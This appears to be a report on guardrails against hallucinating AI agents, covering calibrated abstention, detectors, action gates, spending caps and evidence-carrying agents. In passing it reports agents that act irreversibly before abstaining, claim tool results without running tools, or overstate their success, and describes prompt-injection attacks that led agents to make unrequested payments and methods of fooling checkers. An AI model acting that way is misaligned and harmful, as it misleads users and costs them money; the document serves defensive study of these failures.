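Vision-language models have also begun to influence driving. In 2024 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began pairing a fast driving network with a slower vision-language model that interprets complicated scenes. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres per second, so a model that takes a second to respond is too slow for emergency braking. Such a model can still cause harm by suggesting the wrong lane or speed.

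Other sensors can catch some of these errors. Radar may show that a reported obstacle isn't there, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light. A false report of a green light needs a different check, such as a separate program that only identifies traffic light signals.

Many well-known crashes of automated cars are not evidence about language models. Ma and colleagues mention fatal collisions in which driving software misclassified pedestrians. In the most famous case, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software of an Uber test car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. This was a perception error in a system without a language model.

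In 2023, Microsoft researchers had ChatGPT write code that flew a real drone. Stopping is less safe for a drone than for a robot arm, because a drone falls when its motors stop. On an armed drone, a false identification could kill someone, which is one reason for proposals to ban generative AI in weapons.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

Clear public cases of a hallucinating planner injuring someone are hard to find. Several robot accidents made headlines in 2026, but none has been shown to result from a hallucination. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". That description would fit a fixed routine with a child standing too close at least as well as a planning error.

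Organiser's *Humanoid robot’s attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) describes a robot that aimed kicks at its engineer, for reasons that remain unclear. Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (2026) describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. A fault in balance or motion control could explain the second incident without any language model being involved.

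The lack of clear cases is weak evidence of safety, because few robots with language-model planners work near the public so far, and a company may record an accident simply as a malfunction. Ma and colleagues write in their introduction that misread instructions have led robot arms to damage equipment and nearly injure people, but they name no specific incident there.

If a robot hits a person, the perception program may have missed the person, the planner may have invented a clear path, or the planner may have had the right information and chosen a dangerous route. A video of the collision would look the same in all three cases, so to find the cause, an investigator would need the robot's camera images, the planner's input and output, and the motor commands from the moments before the collision.

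## Making the model abstain and detecting false claims

A guardrail is any mechanism, inside or outside the model, that prevents or limits harm from false outputs. Some guardrails work before a payment system, a clinician or a robot acts on the model's statements. Some of these get the model to abstain when it is unsure, and others look for signs that a claim is false. In both cases, someone has to decide how much certainty to require, which depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

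### When to answer

Ordinary tests reward guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question itself and setting the penalty for errors to match it. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. For an answer that has a probability p of being correct:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

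This is positive, and answering is therefore worthwhile, only if p is greater than the target t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which appears to be a slip.) A random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is worthwhile only if the target is below about 0.003.

### When to act

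The same reasoning works for actions, with money in place of points. Suppose a correct action brings a benefit B, a wrong one causes a loss L, and doing nothing brings zero. If p is the probability that every action-critical claim is true, then:

expected gain = p × B − (1 − p) × L

The gain is positive only if:

p > L/(B + L)

Suppose an agent saves $5 of a clerk's time whenever it pays an invoice correctly, and loses $5,000 when it pays the wrong account. It should pay only if p, the probability that the payment is correct, is above 5,000/5,005, or about 0.999. An agent that paid every invoice and was right 99% of the time would lose about $45 per invoice on average.

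The threshold applies to the whole action. If a payment depends on four independent claims, each must have about a 99.975% chance of being true for all four to be true 99.9% of the time.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold from the cost of acting wrongly and the cost of wrongly holding back. In one example, unnecessary support for a student costs 100, while failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Helping has the lower expected cost when the chance of dropping out exceeds about 9%.

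Many agents can also ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives that if the person always decides correctly and asking costs c, acting alone is better only if p > 1 − c/L. If a clerk can check the invoice for $2, the threshold for paying without a check rises from 0.999 to 0.9996. Asking is better than doing nothing if p × $5 exceeds $2, so the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.9996. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) covers a milder case, in which sending a support request to the wrong team costs five times as much as sorting it by hand, so software should route a request by itself only if p is at least 0.80.

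Operators can often lower L more easily than raise p. If a payment limit caps the loss at $50, the threshold for the same $5 benefit falls to about 0.91.

### How accurate stated confidence is

These formulas need a value for p, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model for a confidence estimate. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support relying on that estimate at a threshold of 0.999.

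The best models do reasonably well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. It graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time would score 0.1875.

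Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing. But 200 questions are too few to test a threshold of 0.999, because a model that errs once in 500 answers and one that errs once in 1,000 would both probably finish without a mistake.

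The gap between predicted and actual success is much larger on longer and harder tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of their tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents running on GPT-5.1 overestimated their success rate on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave 100 open conjectures in geometry to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one at 62% on average, and it resolved about 10%.

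A firm can correct an overconfident model's estimates by checking past claims for which the model stated 99% confidence and replacing 99% with the share that were true. This helps only if the model tends to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

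*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The model stated about 99% confidence whether it was right or wrong, and 68% of its factual answers were both confident and false. Correcting the stated confidence afterward can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because both get about the same value.

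A model can estimate p well and still make a bad decision. Yamin and colleagues found that small models often chose actions that contradicted the probability they had just stated, and that they changed the probability when only the payoffs had changed. According to *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), agents adapted only weakly to costs unless the prompt contained explicit probability estimates. Having ordinary code compare p with the threshold is therefore safer than asking the model to do it.

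### Training models to abstain

Developers can instead train a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a target given in the prompt, but the first attempts failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model on the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, with a random target for each question. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the target was.

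*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the training method scales scores. The method draws several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the responses abstain and half are wrong. The wrong ones score −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After scaling, they count as −1 in both cases, so the training signal no longer reflects the larger penalty.

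Removing the division restored the signal, but the penalty for a wrong answer then grew without limit as the target approached 1. At a target of 0.999 the penalty is 999 points, so a few such errors can dominate training. To prevent this, He and colleagues gradually scaled down all rewards at high targets, which doesn't change the point at which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

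The resulting model did respond to the target. Averaged over eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased a small model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its remaining answers from about 68% to 81%. Almost one in five answers was still wrong at the 90% target. A larger model came much closer to the target on most tests, but on SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for obscure facts, its accuracy fell short by an average of 37 percentage points. This shortfall is worrying for payments, which depend on arbitrary details such as account numbers.

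He and colleagues trained on targets no higher than 0.90 and tested none above 0.95, so their results don't cover a target of 0.999. Both models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. But even Gemini 4 Argon, the most cautious model in the Artificial Analysis figures, was wrong in about 4% of the answers it gave to that firm's hard questions, 40 times the error rate the invoice example allows.

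Other training methods have also had partial success. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence nearly eliminated strongly overconfident errors on a set of search-engine questions, but some errors with moderate confidence remained. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) found that a separately trained answer selector did better than a calibrated confidence filter on one dataset, but did not show reliable abstention on others.

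### Agents that abstain too late

An agent has to abstain before it does anything irreversible, which is harder than declining to answer a question. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a failing tool or two conflicting records. The agent should complete one task and decline or ask a question in the other, so an agent that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero.

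The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining, so a more capable model will not necessarily abstain when it should.

Some agents acted first and abstained afterwards. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure would cancel the flight, find no such seat, and then report that it could not rebook. Its final message looked like a proper abstention, but the traveller no longer had a flight. Liu and colleagues caught such cases by using code to check the log for irreversible tool calls and a second model to judge the final message.

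### Retrieving source documents

A system can search a collection of documents, put the relevant passages in the prompt and have the model answer from them instead of from memory. It should also record which passage supports each claim, so that a person or program can check it.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured how well this works when the evidence is hard to find. Six leading models each answered 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents three times. In one condition they could open only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to search the whole collection.

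Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89% to 78% when it had to search, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 85% to 68%. Fable's cost per correct answer rose from 12 cents to 82 cents, and Gemini's from 18 cents to $1.20. With the whole collection available, the models correctly answered at least 92% of questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that needed five. The last range comes from just seven questions, and an audit showed that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the answers are graded. Sánchez also works for a company, Toryx, rather than an independent testing body.

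Retrieval can't correct a model that misreads the right document. The six models got 11% to 17% of the answers wrong even when only the relevant documents were available. Retrieval also passes on any errors in the documents, including an outdated price or a fake supplier's website. A source that supports one part of an answer doesn't show that the rest is true. Sánchez describes a real incident in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of figures with invented explanations. Checking only the figures would have missed the invented explanations.

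### Comparing repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. A detector can therefore ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measure how much the answers disagree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital of France" count as the same answer, and calculates:

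semantic entropy = −Σ s × ln s

Here s is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. Their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible for three answers, so a detector would have flagged them.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them usually takes further model calls. An alternative that needs no extra samples is to use the probability the model gave each piece of text as it generated it. *CalibraRL* (2026) averages these probabilities to estimate confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that a related measure separates right from wrong answers substantially better than the model's stated confidence does. But many commercial services do not reveal these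 probabilities.

Both signals miss falsehoods that the model produces consistently. When DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in its own name, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. With only two distinct answers, the entropy was at most 0.69, and it would have been zero if the model had answered 2 every time. Sampling a second model doesn't necessarily help either, since all five models in Churilov's test had 104 invented package names in common.

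### A security planner that abstains when its plans disagree

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, February 2026) applies sample comparison to actions. Its planner recommends steps for recovering a computer network after a cyberattack, such as disconnecting an infected server. An action counts as hallucinated if it doesn't bring recovery closer, for example because it patches a vulnerability that doesn't exist. This definition covers bad choices based on correct information as well as false claims.

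At each step, the language model proposes three candidate actions and predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one. The planner then calculates a consistency score from the predictions:

consistency = exp(−0.9 × average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)

If the three predictions are 5, 5 and 5 remaining steps, the consistency is 1, but it drops to about 0.82 if they are 5, 5 and 6. The planner abstains at 0.9 or below, so if the predictions are whole numbers, a difference of one step is enough to make it abstain. It then gets feedback on its preferred action from an expert or a simulated copy of the network, adds the feedback to the prompt and generates new candidate actions. Otherwise it recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

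Hammar and colleagues prove that an operator can choose the threshold to limit the pass rate, the share of hallucinated actions that the check lets through. The operator collects, say, 100 cases in which the preferred action was hallucinated and sorts them by consistency. For a pass rate of at most 5%, the threshold is the 96th-lowest value. A new hallucinated case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of landing above the threshold is 5 in 101. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which can also limit errors in robot planning.

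The proof doesn't limit the share of recommended actions that are hallucinated. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed actions are hallucinated, and the check lets through 5% of the hallucinated ones and half of the 80 sound ones. Then 1 of the 41 recommended actions (2.4%) is hallucinated. If more of the 100 proposals were hallucinated, that share would rise even if both pass rates stayed the same.

The proof also assumes that new cases come independently from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A new kind of attack could violate this assumption, and the model might then make the same wrong prediction three times. A second proof shows that repeated feedback eventually leads to consistent candidates, but only if the model learns from feedback like an ideal statistician.

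In tests on 25 recorded incidents, the planner needed 12.0 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.2 for the next-best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this advantage probably comes from the special training of the planner's small model, not from abstention. The effect of abstention is clearer from a test without it, in which the rate of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

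### Probing internal activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that uses these numbers to estimate how likely an output is to be wrong. To build one, developers run the language model on many examples with known answers, record the activations and train the probe to predict which outputs are wrong.

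*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations contain well-calibrated information about whether its answer is right, but its stated confidence barely reflects this information. Adjusting the stated confidence to match it improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

A probe adds very little computing time, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models don't have. Developers must also collect labelled examples and may have to repeat the work for each new model.

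Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used probes to predict when two open models would choose the wrong tool. On cases where the correct tool had an unfamiliar name, the probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. But among the fifth of those cases that the probes rated least risky, the models still chose the wrong tool 18% to 20% of the time. Probes also can't detect errors outside the model, such as a wrong balance in a database.

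### A second model as judge

A judge is a second model that receives a claim, preferably with the evidence for it, and decides whether the evidence supports it. It can check free text that ordinary code can't interpret. Developers also use judges to authorise whole actions, but here they only assess statements.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models that choose which court ruling supports a legal argument. Some of them, called decision models, return a probability for each option, including "none of these". The researchers left the correct ruling out of 1,670 cases, and the decision models still picked a ruling in 30% to 61% of those cases. Their probabilities for "none of these" were more useful, distinguishing cases that included the correct ruling from cases that didn't with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. A law firm could use this probability to veto another model's citation, setting the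 threshold to balance wrong citations against unnecessary reviews.

A judge's instructions strongly affect its assessments. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated assessments by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work would succeed. The number of errors that Fox and colleagues found in medical notes depended heavily on whether they told the judge to be strict or lenient.

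Each check costs at least one extra model call and some delay. How much it helps depends on the errors the judge misses:

remaining error rate ≈ original error rate × share of errors the judge misses

If a model gets 2% of payments wrong, the judge model must catch at least 95% of those errors to bring the rate down to 0.1%. That is unlikely if both models learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns of such correlated errors. A judge that looks up the account number in the supplier's record is less likely to repeat the first model's mistake than one that only rereads the answer.

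### Hallucination escape

A method that reduces errors in one setting can increase them in another. Qi and colleagues call this "hallucination escape" and demonstrated it for tool calls in a paper dated 2 December 2026. They gave models a request and a list of tools, then changed the correct tool's name, its description, its arguments, or all three. In another setup, they left the correct tool unchanged and added others with similar names. In one example, they renamed an exchange-rate lookup tool from "currency_conversion.get_rate" to "fx_historical_lookup" but kept its description, so the model could still identify the right tool by reading the list.

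Qi and colleagues tested five published methods for reducing tool errors on two small open models. Three of the methods retrain the model, and two adjust its activations while it runs. The methods reduced wrong tool choices by an average of 8.0 percentage points on the original setup, for which the researchers had tuned them. When they renamed the tool, every method did worse than no treatment. For example, Gorilla, a retraining method, cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrong choices from 22.7% to 13.2% on the original setup but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% after the renaming.

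The paper's headline increase of 13.5 points is the sum over the five changed setups, an average of about 2.7 points each. That was still enough to cancel the gain, and none of the five methods reduced either model's errors when averaged over all six setups.

Newer and stronger models are also sensitive to name changes, even without any of these methods. The first two columns of figures below show how often four of these models chose a wrong tool, and the last column also counts wrong arguments.

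| Model | Original setup | Tool renamed | Name, description and arguments changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 28.4% |

The four models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and using it might have reduced these errors. The rates also include calls to tools that don't exist, which usually do little harm.

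The models seem to prefer certain tools whatever the list contains. When Qi and colleagues removed the list and asked each of six models for a tool ten times per request, the most common choice made up 61% to 78% of the answers on average. Once the preferred tool had been replaced, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly 18% of the time on the requests where its preference was weakest and 79% of the time where it was strongest. A detector that treats consistent choices as reliable could therefore rate the choices most likely to be wrong as the most reliable.

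All five methods strengthened these preferences, and those that strengthened them most also increased the average error rate most. This is only a correlation, but a further experiment supports a causal link. When the researchers removed the part of one method's adjustment that matched the preference, the escape disappeared and most of the original improvement remained.

The proposed remedy, EscapeGuard, uses a probe to detect when the model's preference conflicts with the current tool list. When the probe's score is high enough, EscapeGuard increases the model's attention to the tools' names and descriptions, and then to the argument definitions of the chosen tool. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut wrong choices after the renaming from 50.4% to 8.6%, and the average error rate over all six setups from 41.4% to 17.2%. It made the models only 4% to 6% slower.

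EscapeGuard needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it. It worked less well when the list contained tools with similar names, and in those cases Llama still chose wrongly 24.3% of the time. Qi and colleagues have not yet measured escape in long conversations, very large tool collections or lists that change while the agent is working.

EscapeGuard also reduced wrong argument values by less than one percentage point for each of the six models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, 6.5% of the calls to the correct tool still had a wrong, missing or badly formatted value. In a payment, those values include the amount and the account number.

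## Checking each action before it runs

Even with good training and a good detector, a model will sometimes propose a payment to the wrong account. Other guardrails therefore check each proposed action before it runs. Most of them use a gate, which is ordinary program code that allows, holds or blocks the action. A gate protects only the route it controls, so an agent that can also log in to the bank through a web browser can bypass a gate on the payment tool.

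### Tools and credentials

The simplest protection is to give the agent no way to take the action. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and credentials its task requires. An agent that answers questions about invoices needs permission to read them but not to pay them. It can still misstate an amount, but the wrong amount is paid only if a person believes it and makes the payment.

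Credentials often allow much more than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, a service where programmers store code. One common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access. Sixteen of those tools can make changes, and an agent that summarises bug reports needs none of the 16.

Developers can also stop the model from supplying certain arguments. A refund tool can take the customer's identity from the login and accept only that customer's orders, so the refund will fail if the model invents an order number that belongs to someone else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists arguments as one of five levels at which to limit an agent. The others are the tools it can see, which of them the current step needs, the data they return and the authority it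 passes to other agents.

Limiting an agent to the tools it needs, known as least privilege, can also stop legitimate work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a filter that offers a banking agent only the tools each task seems to need. The filter cut the success rate of planted attacks from 46.5% to 11.8%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. Least privilege also can't stop an agent that pays invoices from using a wrong account number, because that agent needs the payment tool.

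### Format checks

A format check compares a tool call with the tool's definition. The version in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tests whether the tool exists, whether the call has the right argument names with none missing, and whether each value has the right type, such as text or a whole number. This blocks garbled calls and calls to invented tools, but it accepts a correctly formatted account number that belongs to the wrong company.

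Some account numbers allow a stricter check. An IBAN, the international format for bank accounts, contains two check digits calculated from the rest of the number. Checking them catches any single wrong digit and all but about one in 97 invented numbers, but it can't catch a real IBAN that belongs to another supplier.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier or a date 180 days off. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of tasks with a wrong result rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The agents often missed visible signs of the error, such as a reply about Manchester when the user had asked about London. The starting rate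 was high partly because the prompts did not list the tools' argument names. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Format checks may also catch few errors. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added a format check to a standard test of tool use, and it blocked nothing in 200 tasks. Most of the errors were calls that were made in the wrong order or did not fit the system's current state.

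A gate can't inspect a call that the agent never makes. Gurram's agents reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because the surrounding program accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same response and ignored the request. Changing the program would prevent much of this.

### Permitted lists and record look-ups

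A list of permitted payees stops payments to invented accounts and to accounts supplied by an attacker. The banking agent in Yu and colleagues' test could pay only accounts that the user had named or had paid before. With this rule and two others, none of the attacks in 288 runs succeeded. But in 8 runs the agent sent the attacker's payment to a different payee, one the user had paid before, and the checks allowed it. The checks also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the new payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

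A list of permitted commands has a similar weakness, because it permits a command in every project even if the command's effects differ between them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The command runs instructions stored in the project, so it is harmless in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

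A gate can also look up the relevant record instead of using a fixed list. Reddy and colleagues tried four such gates on a simulated airline service desk, without planted instructions. One blocked a cancellation unless the booking record showed that the fare, timing and insurance allowed it. Another blocked changes to any record the agent had not read in that session, which directly targets details supplied from memory. With the gates, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once.

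The gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but a gate for baggage charges was wrong 40 times out of 42. Because the gates are fixed code, a faulty rule keeps making the same mistake, so a developer has to audit each rule separately. In this experiment, a call also went ahead if its gate crashed, whereas a payment system should block the call.

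The gate should check a record immediately before the action runs, because the record can change after the agent reads it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that only some changes are a reason to stop the action. An audit note and a failed validation both give a data file a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the file unsafe to use. A gate that rechecks the validation will block fewer legitimate actions than one that rejects every new version.

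### Caps on amount, rate and total

A cap limits the damage without establishing whether a claim is true. Ordinary code can enforce one exactly. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if:

total already sent + new amount ≤ cap

A gate that checks each transfer against a limit blocks every transfer that would break the limit and no others, provided the amounts and the clock are right. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers is harder to enforce, because a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal information. For a given judge, missing fewer violations generally means blocking more harmless emails. Ray proves that a gate can't enforce a rule such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation",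 because it can't take the payment back if the confirmation never comes.

A cap on each payment is not enough by itself:

largest possible loss per day = the smaller of (cap per payment × payments allowed per day) and (cap on the daily total)

An agent that can make 100 payments a day of up to $500 each can lose $50,000 a day. A daily limit of $5,000 cuts that maximum loss by 90%. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, planted text led an agent to send four payments of $10,000 each to a known payee, although the user had only asked a question. A limit of $10,000 per payment would have let all four through. But even a high limit per transfer would have prevented Lobstar Wilde from giving away its whole holding.

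The code should add each payment to the total before sending it. Otherwise, two agents that pay at the same moment may both read the old total, and both payments may pass the check.

The table shows which errors each check would stop in the payment of a $900 invoice.

| Error | Format check | List of known suppliers | $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number one digit short | Stops | Stops | Passes |
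| Invented IBAN | Usually stops | Stops | Passes |
| Another supplier's account number | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| $9,000 instead of $900 | Passes | Passes | Stops |
| $960 instead of $900 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Invoice already paid | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Trial runs

A trial run shows an action's effects before they become final. Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, does this for coding agents' commands. It saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, then runs the command in the sandbox. It summarizes the changed files, attempted network connections, reads of passwords and other secrets, and any output in a short report. A language model compares the report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

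On a set of 682 programming tasks that can lead agents into harmful shortcuts or mistakes, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. In a second set of 102 tasks, a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Of these, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Each task in the second set also had a harmless version with the same request and the same command, so a checker that sees only the command can't tell the two apart. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

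Wu and colleagues created the second set themselves, and each system attempted each task only once. A language model makes the final decision, so Caper, unlike a spending cap, offers no guarantee.

Trial runs are good at exposing false claims about what a command will do, such as that a deletion affects only test data. But restoring a snapshot can't undo an email or a bank transfer, which is why Caper's sandbox has no network access. The PocketOS deletion went over the network to another company's servers, so it would have failed in such a sandbox, and the report would have shown the attempt.

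For payments, the closest equivalent is a preview in which banks in the UK and the euro area can check whether a payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. If the gate sends the supplier's name from the invoice, this check should catch an account number that belongs to another supplier. It would not catch a wrong amount or a second payment of the same invoice.

### Evidence-carrying agents

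In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more general solution, in which every action-critical claim needs evidence from outside the model. They call the result an evidence-carrying agent. They tested it on emails, web pages and documents, but an invoice payment shows how it works:

1. The model reads the invoice and proposes a payment to a certain account for a certain amount.
2. A schema, which is a list written in advance for each type of action, sets out the claims that must be true. Here they could be that the account belongs to the supplier, that the amount matches the approved order and that nobody has paid the invoice yet.
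3. Separate checking programs look for evidence of each claim and issue certificates. A certificate records what the checker found, where and when it found it, how confident it is and whether the source is trusted.
4. Fixed code compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the payment only if every claim has a certificate with enough confidence and a trusted source. If evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it asks a person. It blocks the payment if the evidence contradicts a claim or a required trusted source is missing.
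5. The system logs the decision and the evidence.

The model's own text never counts as evidence, however confident it sounds. The checkers in the study read a web page's underlying code, the text visible in its image, and the description that browsers provide for screen readers. When a claim depends on where content came from, at least one checker must report a trusted origin and none may report an untrusted one.

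Zhang and colleagues measure success by the conversion rate, the share of unsupported action-critical claims that lead to an unsafe action. This is a pass rate per claim rather than per action. They calculated it for 500 tasks containing 1,103 such claims.

| Protection | Claims that led to an unsafe action | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,103 | 100.0% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 547 | 49.6% |
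| Certificates and gate | 0 | 0% |

The test's setup largely determined the results in the first and last rows. An agent with no protection runs whatever the model proposes, so 100% is almost inevitable. The 500 tasks are a subset of 7,488 that the researchers replayed from recorded plans, assuming that every certificate was correct. With perfect checkers, a gate that works as designed can't allow an action when a required claim is unsupported. The replay therefore tests the gate's logic but not the checkers. The 49.6% is more informative, because it shows that about half of the dangerous claims could still cause harm when the agent had written instructions.

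### Results under attack

The tests also gave an attacker control of part of what the agent saw, such as a web page or an email, but not the user's instruction or the tools. Of the 4,805 unsafe tasks in the full replay, 79% contained planted instructions. In the rest, the proposed action depended on a condition that was false or unverified. Safety instructions in the prompt failed to stop 51% of the tasks with planted instructions and 86% of the others, which are closer to ordinary hallucination. All these tasks were chosen because they were unsafe, so the rates don't predict how often a normal invoice agent would go wrong.

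Under similar conditions, language models did badly at judging whole actions. GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of the unsafe actions when it only had to decide whether an action was safe. It allowed 91% when given the list of required claims, and 79% with a second round of deliberation, but it then also rejected 29% of the harmless actions. A majority vote of five answers still allowed 88% of the unsafe actions.

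The range of 79% to 99% is not a general error rate for judges, since the 99% comes from 500 tasks and the other figures from 200 tasks in a single benchmark. With a different prompt, modelled on another security system, GPT-5.4 stopped all 40 ordinary unsafe actions but allowed 7 of 30 designed to fool it. In four of those seven, the user's instruction named a plausible but untrusted web address, for example as the place to pay a bill. The judge allowed the action as what the user wanted, whereas the gate checked the address against a list of trusted sites, and it wasn't there.

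Two smaller tests used certificates that the checkers had actually extracted. In the first, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 harmless tasks. With only 140 unsafe actions tested, the true failure rate could still be above 2%. When the gate used only one checker, 40% of the attacks that relied on false conditions succeeded. In the second test, which used a real web browser, the gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five to the user because it could not verify the web address.

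Attackers can also target the checkers. Before the researchers made four fixes to the checkers, 15% of 1,500 such attacks got past the gate. Afterward, none of 1,700 did. One fix compares images of text to catch letters that look alike but have different computer codes. Without it, every attack that used such letters succeeded. In a separate test, attackers who could remove or rename the fields that describe a piece of content got past the checkers in 428 of 600 attempts. An attacker would normally need access to the company's own systems to change those fields.

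An incomplete schema is a more ordinary danger. If the list for invoice payments omits the condition that the invoice is still unpaid, the gate will approve duplicate payments even if every checker works perfectly. A model that drafts the list can leave out such conditions, so a person who knows the payment process should approve the list.

### Bounding the pass rate

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that the gate allows an action based on a false claim. This can happen in only three ways. The schema may omit the claim, so that nothing checks it. A software fault may let the action bypass the gate. Or a checker may certify a false claim. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent, so:

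pass probability ≤ schema error + implementation error + sum of checker errors

A checker's error is the probability that it certifies a false claim. The sum covers only the false claims behind the action, not every claim in the schema.

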